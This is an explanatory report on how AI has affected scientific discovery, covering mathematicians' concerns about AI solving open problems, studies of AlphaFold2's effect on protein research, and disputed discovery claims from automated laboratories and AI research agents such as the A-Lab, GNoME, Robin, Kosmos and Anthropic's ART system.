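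One reply to the medallists is that mathematicians valued output over understanding long before AI companies did. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees in Proofs and Prompts that understanding is the purpose of the subject. But universities count papers and citations, and he finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for being efficient within it. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to push for different rewards. His reply suggests that mathematicians could provide part of the remedy themselves, though it doesn't refute the medallists' argument.

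The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the October release, saying "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) responded by imagining G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught mathematician Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those strange identities. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all of them could do many new things, some of them useful. He considers this another reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics.

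If he is right, the value of the October results depends on how fast people, or AI systems, can digest them. AI can also help with that. When Moshkovitz could not find a clear statement of what one part of the Unique Games proof achieved, she asked OpenAI's Astra model, which assembled one from claims scattered across the paper. The medallists themselves accept that AI could speed up real understanding. So far, though, solutions have arrived much faster than explanations, so a count of solved problems overstates how much faster mathematics as a whole is advancing.

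### Are good problems running out?

Three days before the declaration, Tao (2026) raised a different worry, that AI is using up good open problems faster than new ones replace them. There are infinitely many open problems, but most are useless. For example, nobody knows the digit of π at position 10^(10^10), and finding it would teach us nothing. Tao compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. A good problem has to be hard enough to require a new idea, within reach of someone who has that idea, and connected to other questions.

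Wilton makes the same point about ownership. He sees open problems as a resource that mathematicians built up over decades or centuries, and that gives the subject its long-term goals and a measure of progress. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, has stopped trying to solve more because AI now solves them.

The worry is reasonable, because at the recent pace the other 68 of the 100 most discussed problems would be solved in about 13 months. The pace may well slow, since the remaining problems are probably harder on average. Solutions also raise new questions. The unit distance result led people to the sum-product problem, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis leaves the worthwhile task of finding a version that a person can follow.

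But good questions have usually come from people who spent years with a subject. In Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams noted that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be. AI's ability to do this well is much less clear than its ability to prove things. In the growth equation for knowledge, a shortage of good questions would lower φ, because each discovery would leave less for the next researcher to find. AI could then solve many problems quickly, but progress would slow once few good questions were left.

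Fear of AI could also make people stop sharing their questions. Antonio Auffinger, a mathematician who works with biologists, argues in a guest post on Tao's blog that the effort of turning an outline into a proof used to protect whoever had the idea. He reports that some colleagues say they will no longer post papers on arXiv, and that trainees rush papers out because they fear others will quickly carry out strategies the trainees have already outlined (Auffinger, 2026, *Open problems, open mathematics*). He now advises his own students to be extra careful about sharing unfinished work. These anecdotes cover a few weeks, but a loss of openness would slow the people who find the questions.

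### Why experimental science is different

OpenAI could try 4,000 problems and fail on more than 3,600 of them because each failure took a few hours of computing, and a checker can reject many wrong proofs without a person reading them. A laboratory that can test 20 hypotheses a year would need 200 years to test 4,000. At a 5.9% success rate, it would confirm about one hypothesis a year.

Experiments also supply facts that reasoning alone can't. Axioms and definitions already determine what follows from them, so a model can in principle work out a proof from material it has. It can't work out from existing papers how a particular protein behaves in a living cell if nobody has made the relevant measurement. Auffinger notes that much of biology advances through new instruments and techniques. The gene-editing tool CRISPR and cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules, let researchers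 manipulate and observe things they couldn't before.

The evidence applies better to fields that resemble mathematics, such as theoretical computer science and parts of theoretical physics. Biology may also benefit indirectly, because biologists often need mathematics that does not exist yet. Decades ago, the mathematical theory of knots unexpectedly helped them understand how enzymes untangle DNA, but someone still had to notice the connection and test it on real enzymes.

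## What did AlphaFold change in biology?

The best evidence on how AI affects discovery in biology concerns AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, and databases hold hundreds of millions of these sequences. Finding a shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). In about fifty years, experimenters had worked out the shapes of some 130,000 different proteins, fewer than 0.1% of those with a known sequence.

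### From sequence to shape

A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, and checking them all, even at 10¹³ a second, would take far longer than the age of the universe. AlphaFold2 instead relies mainly on evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation that makes one bulkier may stop the protein from working unless the other becomes smaller, so across many species the two tend to change together. AlphaFold2 compares related sequences from many organisms, uses these patterns to estimate which parts of the chain lie close together, and builds a shape that fits. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 experimental structures and some of the system's own most confident predictions.

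A competition called CASP has tested such programs every two years since 1994. Entrants receive the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and assessors consider a score of 90 as accurate as an experiment. Up to 2016, the winners' average rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold2 astonished the field in 2020 by scoring nearly 90.

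In July 2021 DeepMind published the code and about 365,000 predicted structures, including almost every human protein. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026) calls the release "one of the most discrete and well-defined AI shocks to any scientific field". It makes a good natural experiment because it was sudden and unexpected and affected proteins unequally. The predictions added little for proteins that already had experimental structures, but for most others they gave biologists the first detailed picture.

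### Is a predicted structure new knowledge?

AlphaFold2's predictions were new to the public record, because nobody could reliably work out most of these protein shapes from the data until DeepMind built the network. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, point out that structural biologists had all of its inputs before 2021. One could argue that AlphaFold2 therefore only gave people access to what public data already implied, and in that sense the shapes resemble Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, which was implicit in two separate literatures. But working out what the data implied still created knowledge, just as proving a theorem does even though the theorem is implicit in its axioms.

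It is less clear that anyone has shown AlphaFold's predictions to be right. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) of the Innovation Growth Lab, a policy research group, write in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* that this type of AI "does not generate new scientific knowledge", and see it as an engineering solution that can redirect research. A team that included Berkeley Lab scientists compared predictions with experimental data and, the lab reports, considers the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses". Hill and Stein cite an estimate that about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold2 places with very high confidence are in meaningfully wrong positions. Some proteins also switch between shapes, and Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) found that AlphaFold and similar programs often predict one shape well but get the alternatives wrong or miss them.

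Calling AlphaFold's predictions hypotheses slightly understates their reliability, because blind tests have measured how often they are right. They are more like readings from an instrument with a known error rate. The tests show they are reliable as a group, but researchers may still need an experiment to settle the details of any one protein, especially if a drug has to fit it exactly.

Hill and Stein describe a study of fertilisation that went from an AlphaFold prediction to a result confirmed by experiment. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein with no known role in reproduction, which led the team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and recognise Bouncer. They confirmed this with further experiments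 and published the result in *Cell* in 2024.

### Difference-in-differences

One success can't show how much research AlphaFold2 changed overall. Counting papers before and after July 2021 wouldn't show it either, because biology was growing anyway. Hill and Stein therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. The numbers in this example are invented:

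| Proteins | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experimental structure before AlphaFold2 | 100 | 150 | 50% |
| Experimental structure already known | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20% |

If both groups would otherwise have grown by 20%, the first would have reached 120 papers. It reached 150, so the estimated effect is 150/120 = 1.25, or 25% more papers. Comparing absolute gains instead of growth rates would make AlphaFold2 look harmful, because the second group gained 200 papers and the first only 50.

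The method works only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AlphaFold2. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups grew at similar rates in earlier years.

The result is also only relative. Suppose AlphaFold2 had led to no extra papers, but biologists had written 27 papers in the first group instead of the second. The totals would be 147 and 1,173 instead of 120 and 1,200, and the method would still give an effect of about 25% (1.47/1.173). The result therefore doesn't show that there was more research, since biologists may only have changed what they worked on.

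### More research on neglected proteins

Hill and Stein first looked at experimental structural biologists, whom journals require to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. After removing duplicates and Covid-19 proteins, Hill and Stein had 61,638 structures deposited between 2017 and early 2024. Deposits continued at almost the same rate after AlphaFold2 came out. For over 60% of the latest deposits, scientists had collected the data after the release, so they weren't just finishing old projects. They also didn't move noticeably towards proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts badly.

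Structural biologists used AlphaFold2's predictions to help solve structures by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, scientists fire X-rays at a protein crystal and reconstruct the protein's shape from the pattern of scattered rays. This is much easier if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Among proteins with no similar structure in the archive of experimental structures, the share solved from a starting structure rose by 21 percentage points from just under half, because AlphaFold2 could supply the missing one. By the end of the period, more than half of those solved this way started from an AlphaFold2 prediction.

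Easier reconstruction didn't visibly raise the number of structures deposited, probably because the earlier steps of producing, purifying and often crystallising the protein limit experimenters. Mohnen and Gans note that in one large American programme, fewer than 3% of the selected proteins led to a deposited structure. The rate of deposits held steady after AlphaFold2, but without it the rate might have fallen or risen.

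To measure the wider effects, Hill and Stein used a catalogue of 546,646 proteins in which expert curators link each protein to good papers about it. They excluded papers on structures and compared proteins that had an experimental structure before AlphaFold2, about 8% of the catalogue, with the rest. Research on the two groups had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on the solved ones, depending on how one counts papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference was 35 to 40%. The increase appeared first in papers on what proteins do, then around 2023 in papers on disease and on interactions between proteins.

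These data are better than a raw paper count because the curators leave out redundant papers and those with weak evidence. But the 16 to 25% increase applies only to proteins without a known structure. Each protein with a known structure had 9 to 18 times as many papers as one without, so the unsolved proteins accounted for only about half of the papers. Even if none of the increase came at the expense of other proteins, protein research as a whole would have grown by only about 10%.

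Hill and Stein also checked whether AlphaFold2 caused the increase. In 2024, papers on previously unsolved proteins were about 50% more likely to cite its core papers than papers on solved ones. That supports their explanation, but only about 2% of all the protein papers cited AlphaFold2. If the relative increase consisted entirely of extra papers on unsolved proteins, they would make up more than a quarter of the 2024 total for those proteins, but at most about 3% of that total cited AlphaFold2. Hill and Stein suspect that many users don't cite it. Other researchers may have followed up findings that came from AlphaFold2 without using it themselves, but something else may also have contributed to the increase.

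A second check used an incidental limit of the database, which has no predictions for chains shorter than 15 amino acids. Hill and Stein compared proteins just above and below this limit and again found more research on those with predictions. But the estimated increase for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, so this check supports only the direction of the effect, not its size.

### No sign yet of more drug research

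The third part of the study covered an early stage of drug development, when researchers test whether small molecules bind to a protein. In a public database of these tests, Hill and Stein found no significant increase up to 2024 in tests on proteins with previously unsolved structures.

This is weak evidence that there was no effect, because only 1% of the proteins in the catalogue had any such test, the estimates are imprecise, and drug companies keep much of this work private. A delay is also plausible, since companies want evidence that a protein matters in a disease before they test drugs on it, and biologists knew little about most of the proteins whose structures were unsolved. The growth in disease papers since 2023 may be the start of that evidence. Hill argued in Kellogg Insight's *What Happens When AI Transforms a Specialized Field Overnight?* (2026) that drug discovery has so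 many bottlenecks that fully automating any single task would not meaningfully speed it up.

### Did users become more productive?

In the Innovation Growth Lab's study, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched scientists who cited AlphaFold2 with structural biologists who had similar publication records, disciplines and locations. After adopting AlphaFold2, the first group deposited 45 to 49% more experimental structures than the comparison group. They also tended to work on more unusual proteins, though their results were less detailed. Yet they published only 2.5% more papers, so counting only papers would have missed most of the difference.

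Google DeepMind (2025), which supported the study but did not control it, describes the result as users seeing an increase of over 40% in novel structures. That wording suggests cause and effect, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say they can't establish. A laboratory that has just won a large grant may both adopt new tools and deposit more structures, and matching on past publications wouldn't account for the grant.

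Hill and Stein could have found an almost constant total even if AlphaFold2 caused the whole difference. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, found that 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold2. If AlphaFold2 had increased the number of those deposits by 47%, the total would be only about 7% higher, and ordinary fluctuations could easily hide an increase of that size.

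### New proteins or familiar ones?

The other two studies seem to contradict each other about what structural biologists worked on after AlphaFold2. Sun and colleagues classed a deposited protein as novel if nobody had deposited a protein with a sequence at least 70% identical more than a year earlier. Before AlphaFold2, the share of novel proteins was falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After the release, the share held roughly steady, which left it 4.4 points above the old trend by late 2024.

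The change was concentrated in proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently and in papers that cite it. Sun and colleagues think a general trend would not easily explain this, but they can't rule out effects of laboratories reopening after the pandemic. The link with citations is weaker evidence than it seems, because scientists need AlphaFold2 most when a protein has no solved relative. Those who had chosen a novel protein anyway would therefore also be more likely to cite it.

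Mohnen and Gans compared 530,495 proteins by the share of each chain that AlphaFold2 predicts with usable confidence. After the release, a fully covered protein received 41% more deposits than one with no usable prediction, and 64% more if it already had an experimental structure. Almost no proteins have zero coverage, so comparing the best-covered quarter with the worst-covered quarter is more realistic. The difference is then 14%, or 21% for proteins that already had an experimental structure.

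First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise with coverage, and those that scientists did solve were more often close to known ones. The kind of data changed as well:

| Type of deposit | Change for a fully covered protein, relative to one with no coverage |
|---|---|
| New shape of a protein already in the archive | +41% |
| Protein bound to a biologically relevant molecule | +22% |
| First structure in a family of similar proteins | −49% |
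| Fold unlike anything in the archive | −62% |

Scientists apparently used the predictions as a starting point for questions that AlphaFold2 can't answer, such as how a protein moves or binds a drug. This work deepens knowledge of familiar proteins, but Mohnen and Gans worry about its effect on future AI, which will train on today's experiments. Laboratories get little reward for solving an unfamiliar protein that would mainly help train later models. The pattern resembles Gans's earlier theory of "working to the AI", in which scientists stay within the range where AI is most useful.

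Some of the declines in the table may have causes other than AlphaFold2. When Mohnen and Gans repeated the analysis with a pretend release date in 2016, they again found a decline in first structures. Part of the shift towards familiar proteins therefore began before AlphaFold2, perhaps because scientists had already solved the easiest targets.

### Fitting the results together

| Study | Comparison | Main result |
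|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein | Proteins without an earlier structure and proteins with one | Relatively more basic research on those without |
| Ampudia Vicente and Richardson | AlphaFold2 users and similar researchers | Users deposited more structures |
| Sun and colleagues | Structural biology before and after the release | The decline in novel proteins stopped |
| Mohnen and Gans | Proteins with more and less usable predictions | More follow-up work, but no rise in first structures |

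Mohnen and Gans's 41% doesn't conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of structures stayed nearly constant. Mohnen and Gans's method removes any change that affected all proteins equally, so the 41% reflects which proteins experimenters worked on, not how many structures the field produced.

The two studies disagree about novelty partly because they define it differently. Sun and colleagues set the limit at 70% shared sequence, so they count a protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one as novel. Mohnen and Gans set the limit at 50% and would normally put that protein in the same family as the solved one. If structural biologists moved to new proteins that were fairly close to known ones, Sun and colleagues would find more novelty, while Mohnen and Gans would find less exploration. Definitions may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies'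 findings on confidently predicted proteins also conflict. It remains unclear whether AlphaFold2 led experimenters to study less familiar proteins.

The evidence on other biologists is more consistent. Sun and colleagues looked at papers that use structural knowledge and found that, by 2025, the share about genes without an experimental structure was about 5 percentage points higher than expected. Hill and Stein's results agree, although the two teams used different databases and comparison groups. So AlphaFold2 probably broadened research on what proteins do, even if structural experiments stayed closer to known proteins. This means AI does not inevitably narrow research topics, as Hao and colleagues found it had across the natural sciences.

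### What the method can't show about language models

Comparing proteins avoids several weaknesses of paper counts. It doesn't rely on scientists' estimates of their own speed, and the result can't be due only to ambitious people adopting AI first. It also removes influences that affect all proteins equally, such as easier writing with a chatbot. The main remaining doubt is whether something else affected some proteins more than others. The effect in Hill and Stein's data was largest in 2023 and 2024, when scientists were also starting to use language models. If chatbots helped most with unfamiliar proteins, they could explain part of the increase.

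The method is hard to apply to language models. ChatGPT became available to every field at once, and no group of scientific questions was clearly out of its reach. Companies also replace the models every few months, so no single date separates before from after. Language models also help write the papers that researchers would count, whereas AlphaFold2 only predicts structures.

For the same reason, the lack of an effect on early drug research is weak evidence about more general AI. AlphaFold2 removed one bottleneck, but biologists still had to work out what thousands of unfamiliar proteins do. A system that could also plan, run and interpret the experiments needed for that might have a much larger effect.

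## Do automated laboratories and AI research agents find anything new?

With AlphaFold2, people still had to do the experiments. Automated laboratories could in principle ease that bottleneck, because they connect software that chooses experiments to robots that carry them out. AI research agents read papers, form hypotheses and analyse data, but people usually still do the laboratory work. Developers of both have announced discoveries since 2023, and specialists have disputed several of them.

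### How the loop works

An automated laboratory repeats five steps. Software proposes something to try, such as a recipe for a compound. Robots make it, and instruments measure the product. Software then interprets the measurement, for instance to identify the compound in a powder, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) calls a laboratory "self-driving" only if the loop includes the last two steps, which excludes a robot that works through a fixed list.

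Choosing the right experiments can matter more than running them quickly. Suppose a reaction works best at some temperature between 500 and 1,500 °C, and each test shows whether the furnace was too hot or too cold. Testing every tenth degree takes about 100 experiments, while halving the range each time gets within 10 degrees in seven. But a single misread result sends the search into the wrong half, so an automated laboratory that searches this way has to interpret each result correctly.

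The number of experiments, the number that succeed and the number of new findings can differ greatly. An early example is Adam, a robot that King's group built to study yeast, which could start over a thousand experiments a day. In 2009 King and colleagues reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes code for 13 "orphan" enzymes, whose genes were thought to be unknown, and that the experiments supported 12 of the hypotheses. The team then searched the literature by hand and found that strong evidence for six of those 12 had already been published. Adam had treated those enzymes as orphans because its database was incomplete.

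### The A-Lab's 41 materials

The best-known dispute concerns the A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. They gave it 58 target compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Software trained on published recipes chose the starting powders and the furnace temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then ground up the product and X-rayed it. If less than half of the product was the target, another program suggested a new recipe.

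| The A-Lab's 17 days | Count |
|---|---|
| Recipes tried | 355 (about 21 a day) |
| Recipes that produced the target, according to the software | About 131 (37%) |
| Targets obtained, according to the software | 41 of 58 (71%) |
| New materials, according to the critics | 0 |

Thirty-five of the 41 came from recipes based on the literature, so learning from failed attempts added only six.

The disagreement is about how the software analysed the X-ray patterns. Layers of atoms a distance d apart strongly reflect X-rays of wavelength λ at the angle θ where λ = 2d sin θ. With the usual wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), layers 3 ångströms apart give a peak at 29.7 degrees, since instruments record 2θ. A crystal contains many sets of layers, so a powder gives a pattern of peaks. In the standard analysis, called Rietveld refinement, a program calculates the pattern for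 a proposed structure and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern fits the measured one.

If two metals occupy alternate layers, the arrangement repeats only every 6 ångströms, which adds a peak at 14.7 degrees. If the metals mix at random, that peak disappears and the one at 29.7 degrees stays. The extra peak can be weak, so a program may report a good fit to the ordered structure even though the sample is disordered. Chemists often already know the disordered version. For example, magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion.

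In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined 43 products, the original 41 and two from follow-up work. They concluded that none was a new material and that about two-thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted compounds. They also judged that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable.

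The way researchers predict materials makes this mistake more likely, because they usually do the calculations for absolute zero and give each element its own positions in the crystal. Heat favours mixing. If two elements share a set of positions equally, mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In a furnace at 1,200 kelvin (927 °C), this is about 0.07 electronvolts per position, enough to outweigh a small calculated energy advantage for the ordered version.

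Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley team, acknowledged in a public reply that a person could do a better refinement. He said the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The paper also called a target new to the laboratory if it was missing from the recipe software's training data, which is a much easier standard to meet than being new to chemistry.

His reply fairly defends the robots, which kept a difficult kind of chemistry going for 17 days, but it doesn't justify the word "novel" in the title. Making a known compound from a recipe the software had never seen is at best a rediscovery, and even that is in doubt when the software misidentifies the product.

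### GNoME's 380,000 crystals

Some of the stability data behind the A-Lab's targets came from Google DeepMind, which had just published a far larger set of predictions. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, 2023) used a neural network called GNoME to predict 2.2 million crystal structures. They classified about 380,000 of these as stable, meaning that no combination of other known or predicted compounds of the same elements had a lower calculated energy.

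Experimenters had independently made 736 of the structures GNoME predicted, a number equal to about 0.2% of its stable set of 380,000. These matches are good evidence that GNoME's predictions can be right, but they don't count as new materials because people had made those crystals without its help. At the A-Lab's pace of 58 targets in 17 days, trying all 380,000 would take about 305 years.

In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the AI-predicted compounds and found "scant evidence" of any that were novel, credible and useful. Many were simple variations on known compounds, and thousands contained scarce radioactive elements such as promethium. They preferred to call the predictions proposed compounds rather than materials, because they thought a material should have some demonstrated use.

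Blind tests measured AlphaFold2's error rate, so biologists could use a prediction before anyone had checked it. A chemist who picks a GNoME crystal has a calculated energy for it, but no comparable figure for how likely it is to form in a furnace.

### Robin's eye drug

Robin is a group of AI agents from FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) used it to look for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. A layer of support cells behind the retina swallows the debris that light-sensing cells shed every day, and in this disease those support cells fail. Robin read the literature and proposed drugs that might make the support cells swallow more debris.

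People tested the first batch of suggestions on cells. One that worked was Y-27632, a laboratory chemical that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. Robin analysed the data and suggested measuring gene activity in the treated cells. The measurements pointed to a gene for a pump that removes fats. Robin then proposed more drugs, and the best performer was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which Japan approved for glaucoma in 2014.

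The team presented ripasudil as a new candidate for treating dry macular degeneration, but much of the idea had already been published. In 2015, Zandi and colleagues linked ROCK to macular degeneration through its effect on immune cells. In 2016, Croze and colleagues reported that Y-27632, which blocks ROCK as ripasudil does, helps the same type of support cell attach, multiply and close wounds. The team was new in proposing ripasudil for the dry form and in providing evidence that it increases swallowing by these cells.

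Robin's hypothesis therefore belongs on the third step of the scale, joining published findings, like Swanson's about fish oil. It got further than Swanson's did in 1986 because the same paper reported an experiment, though only on cells in a dish. A drug that makes cells swallow more debris may still not help a patient's sight.

### How often is Kosmos right?

Edison Scientific, a FutureHouse spin-out, followed Robin with Kosmos in November 2025. A user gives Kosmos a dataset and a goal, and it analyses data and reads papers for up to 12 hours. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) report that an average run reads about 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code. Independent scientists graded 102 statements from Kosmos's reports.

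| Type of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 (57.9%) |
| All | 81 of 102 (79.4%) |

Kosmos was least accurate in interpretation, where a new finding is most likely to appear. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on three data results that each have an 85.5% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all three will be right only about 62% of the time.

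Mitchener and colleagues describe seven discoveries. Three reproduced findings from preprints or unpublished manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during its runs, and the team counts the other four as new contributions. One is an analysis of genetic data suggesting that high levels of the enzyme SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart. These results came mainly from existing datasets, so most still need an experiment to test them.

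Three of the seven findings repeated earlier work. They are useful evidence of the system's ability, especially where the earlier work was unpublished and could not have been in the training data. The seven were chosen as examples, so four new findings out of seven is not a success rate per attempt. Collaborators estimated that one long run did about six months of their own work, but their estimate is no more reliable than other people's estimates of time saved, and it leaves out the time needed to find the one in five statements that are wrong.

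### 950 agents and a pattern in viral DNA

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had set up a biology laboratory earlier that year, and reported the laboratory's first result. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that the company's model found the system with "only high-level direction" from Anthropic's scientists. CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that became the standard tool for editing genes. Biologists first noticed it as an odd series of repeats in bacterial DNA.

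The agents searched for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues argue in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features someone chose in advance, so they miss other kinds of anomaly. An expert can spot those by reading the DNA, but the databases already hold billions of protein sequences, too many for experts to read, and double in size every four years.

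*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes AI agents that worked from one research brief, written by a team of people, for 21.5 hours in 949 sessions without further human input. Starting from 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins, the agents collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

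An agent made the finding during a detour, when it was reading raw DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". The system, which the team named ART, occurs in phage DNA and consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but the array and the partner gene were new.

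Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the array produces distinct short RNAs. In published data from one phage, these RNAs made up up to 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something it doesn't use. But Yoon and colleagues had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody has shown that ART edits genes.

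### Who saw it first?

Before it filed its report, the agent compared the repeats with known systems and searched the literature to check whether they were new. That search could not have found unpublished work. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a specialist in these enzymes at the University of Copenhagen, said that drafts of his doctoral thesis already described the same pattern. *UG/Abi*, which he wrote with Gao and other colleagues, had described a diverse family of the enzymes in bacteria.

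Mestre had kept his drafts and analyses in a private Claude account, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). He calls the two results "essentially the same finding". He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on earlier knowledge and human direction to a greater extent than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) says his team had shared its research with Claude.

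Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that the model didn't simply recall its finding. The session transcripts show it examining the DNA directly, and the researchers traced this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. But a hint in the training data could still have led it to look beside this enzyme in the first place.

Mestre's claim affects who deserves credit for ART more than whether it was new. Even if he is right, ART was new to the public record in September, because his thesis is unpublished. But a person would have found it first, without 950 agents. Outsiders can't compare his thesis with ART until he publishes it.

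Other biologists mostly questioned the importance of the result. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* quotes a biologist who wrote in a widely shared post that finding strange clusters of genes and repeats is often the easy part. The chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Recul reports a range of views. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR editing and a co-author of Mestre's earlier paper, called the work "genuinely intriguing". Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts direct them, and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.

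Zhang's laboratory had earlier found a group of systems called TIGR-Tas by searching databases with the help of a protein language model. Like ART, these systems occur mostly in phages and have CRISPR-like repeats. The McGovern Institute at MIT reports that the team identified over 20,000 of the systems' proteins and worked out that the repeats encode an RNA guide. With ART, the agents did the searching, but the array's function is still unknown. People had also used repeats as a search key before, so a conventional program could probably have found ART if someone had thought to look for repeats near these enzymes. The agents' advantage was that they found it without a person having to suggest that search.

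ART is a validated result in the narrow sense that the pattern exists, anyone can check it in the databases, and the RNAs are real. It is probably a new result obtained by known methods, which is the fourth step on the scale. A new gene-editing tool would be much more important, but it is still only a hope.

### Experiments with a number to improve

Automated laboratories have a better record when a single measurement determines success. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models produced at least one working design for 14 of 15 targets, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs worked, or 27%.

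According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, Anthropic told reporters that a 10 to 15% success rate is typical in the field. At that rate, 1,320 designs would have produced 132 to 198 successes. The comparison is rough, because some targets are much easier than others. Still, two outside companies made and tested the proteins, which is a stronger check than the A-Lab's own software could provide. One of them, Adaptyv Bio, runs an automated laboratory that accepts designs from people or AI agents over the internet, and it released the sequences and measurements.

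These binders are new, since the models designed them from scratch, and experiments show that they bind. Each success therefore creates a small piece of knowledge. Clinical trials would determine whether any of them could become a medicine.

Automated laboratories can also improve enzymes. *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering* describes a robotic laboratory that needs only a starting sequence and a measurable goal. In four weeks, it tested fewer than 500 variants of one enzyme and produced one that was 26 times as active at neutral pH as the original. An enzyme of 300 amino acids has 5,700 possible single changes and about 16 million possible pairs, so the result depended on the software choosing good variants to test.

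OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger experiment in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to find cheaper mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. The system tested about 36,000 mixtures over six rounds and cut the cost of producing one test protein by 40%. This result is useful, but it is one improved process, so anyone who judged the project by its experiments per day would greatly overestimate how much it discovered.

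In all three projects, people chose the quantity to improve, and the instrument measured it clearly. The A-Lab instead had to determine what it had made, and whether chemists already knew of it, from an X-ray diffraction pattern that fits more than one structure.

### The slowest stage

Testing ideas now takes longer than proposing them. GNoME has predicted hundreds of thousands of crystals that no one has tried to make, and scientists using AI report growing backlogs of untested hypotheses. Physical testing is the limit for tasks such as binder design, so more robots would directly raise the number of results. The Next Web notes that making and measuring the proteins still takes weeks, whatever software designed them.

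For claims about what something is or does, the slowest work comes after the robot has finished. Suppose a crystallographer needs two days to establish the structure of each A-Lab product. Checking all 41 products would take 82 days, after the 17 days spent making them. Doubling the robots' speed would shorten the 99-day project by only 9%, while halving the checking time would shorten it by 41%. With Kosmos, the slow work is finding out which interpretations are wrong, and with ART it is working out the function.

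Better records could speed up both testing and interpretation. Yuheng Ding (2026), in *Scaling Science*, argues that papers leave out most failed experiments, so models learn mainly from successes. In a study Ding cites, a model trained on old laboratory records, including failures, chose conditions for making crystals that worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. Automated laboratories can record every failure at almost no extra cost, and sharing those records would save others from repeating failed experiments, though it would not reveal what an unfamiliar enzyme does.

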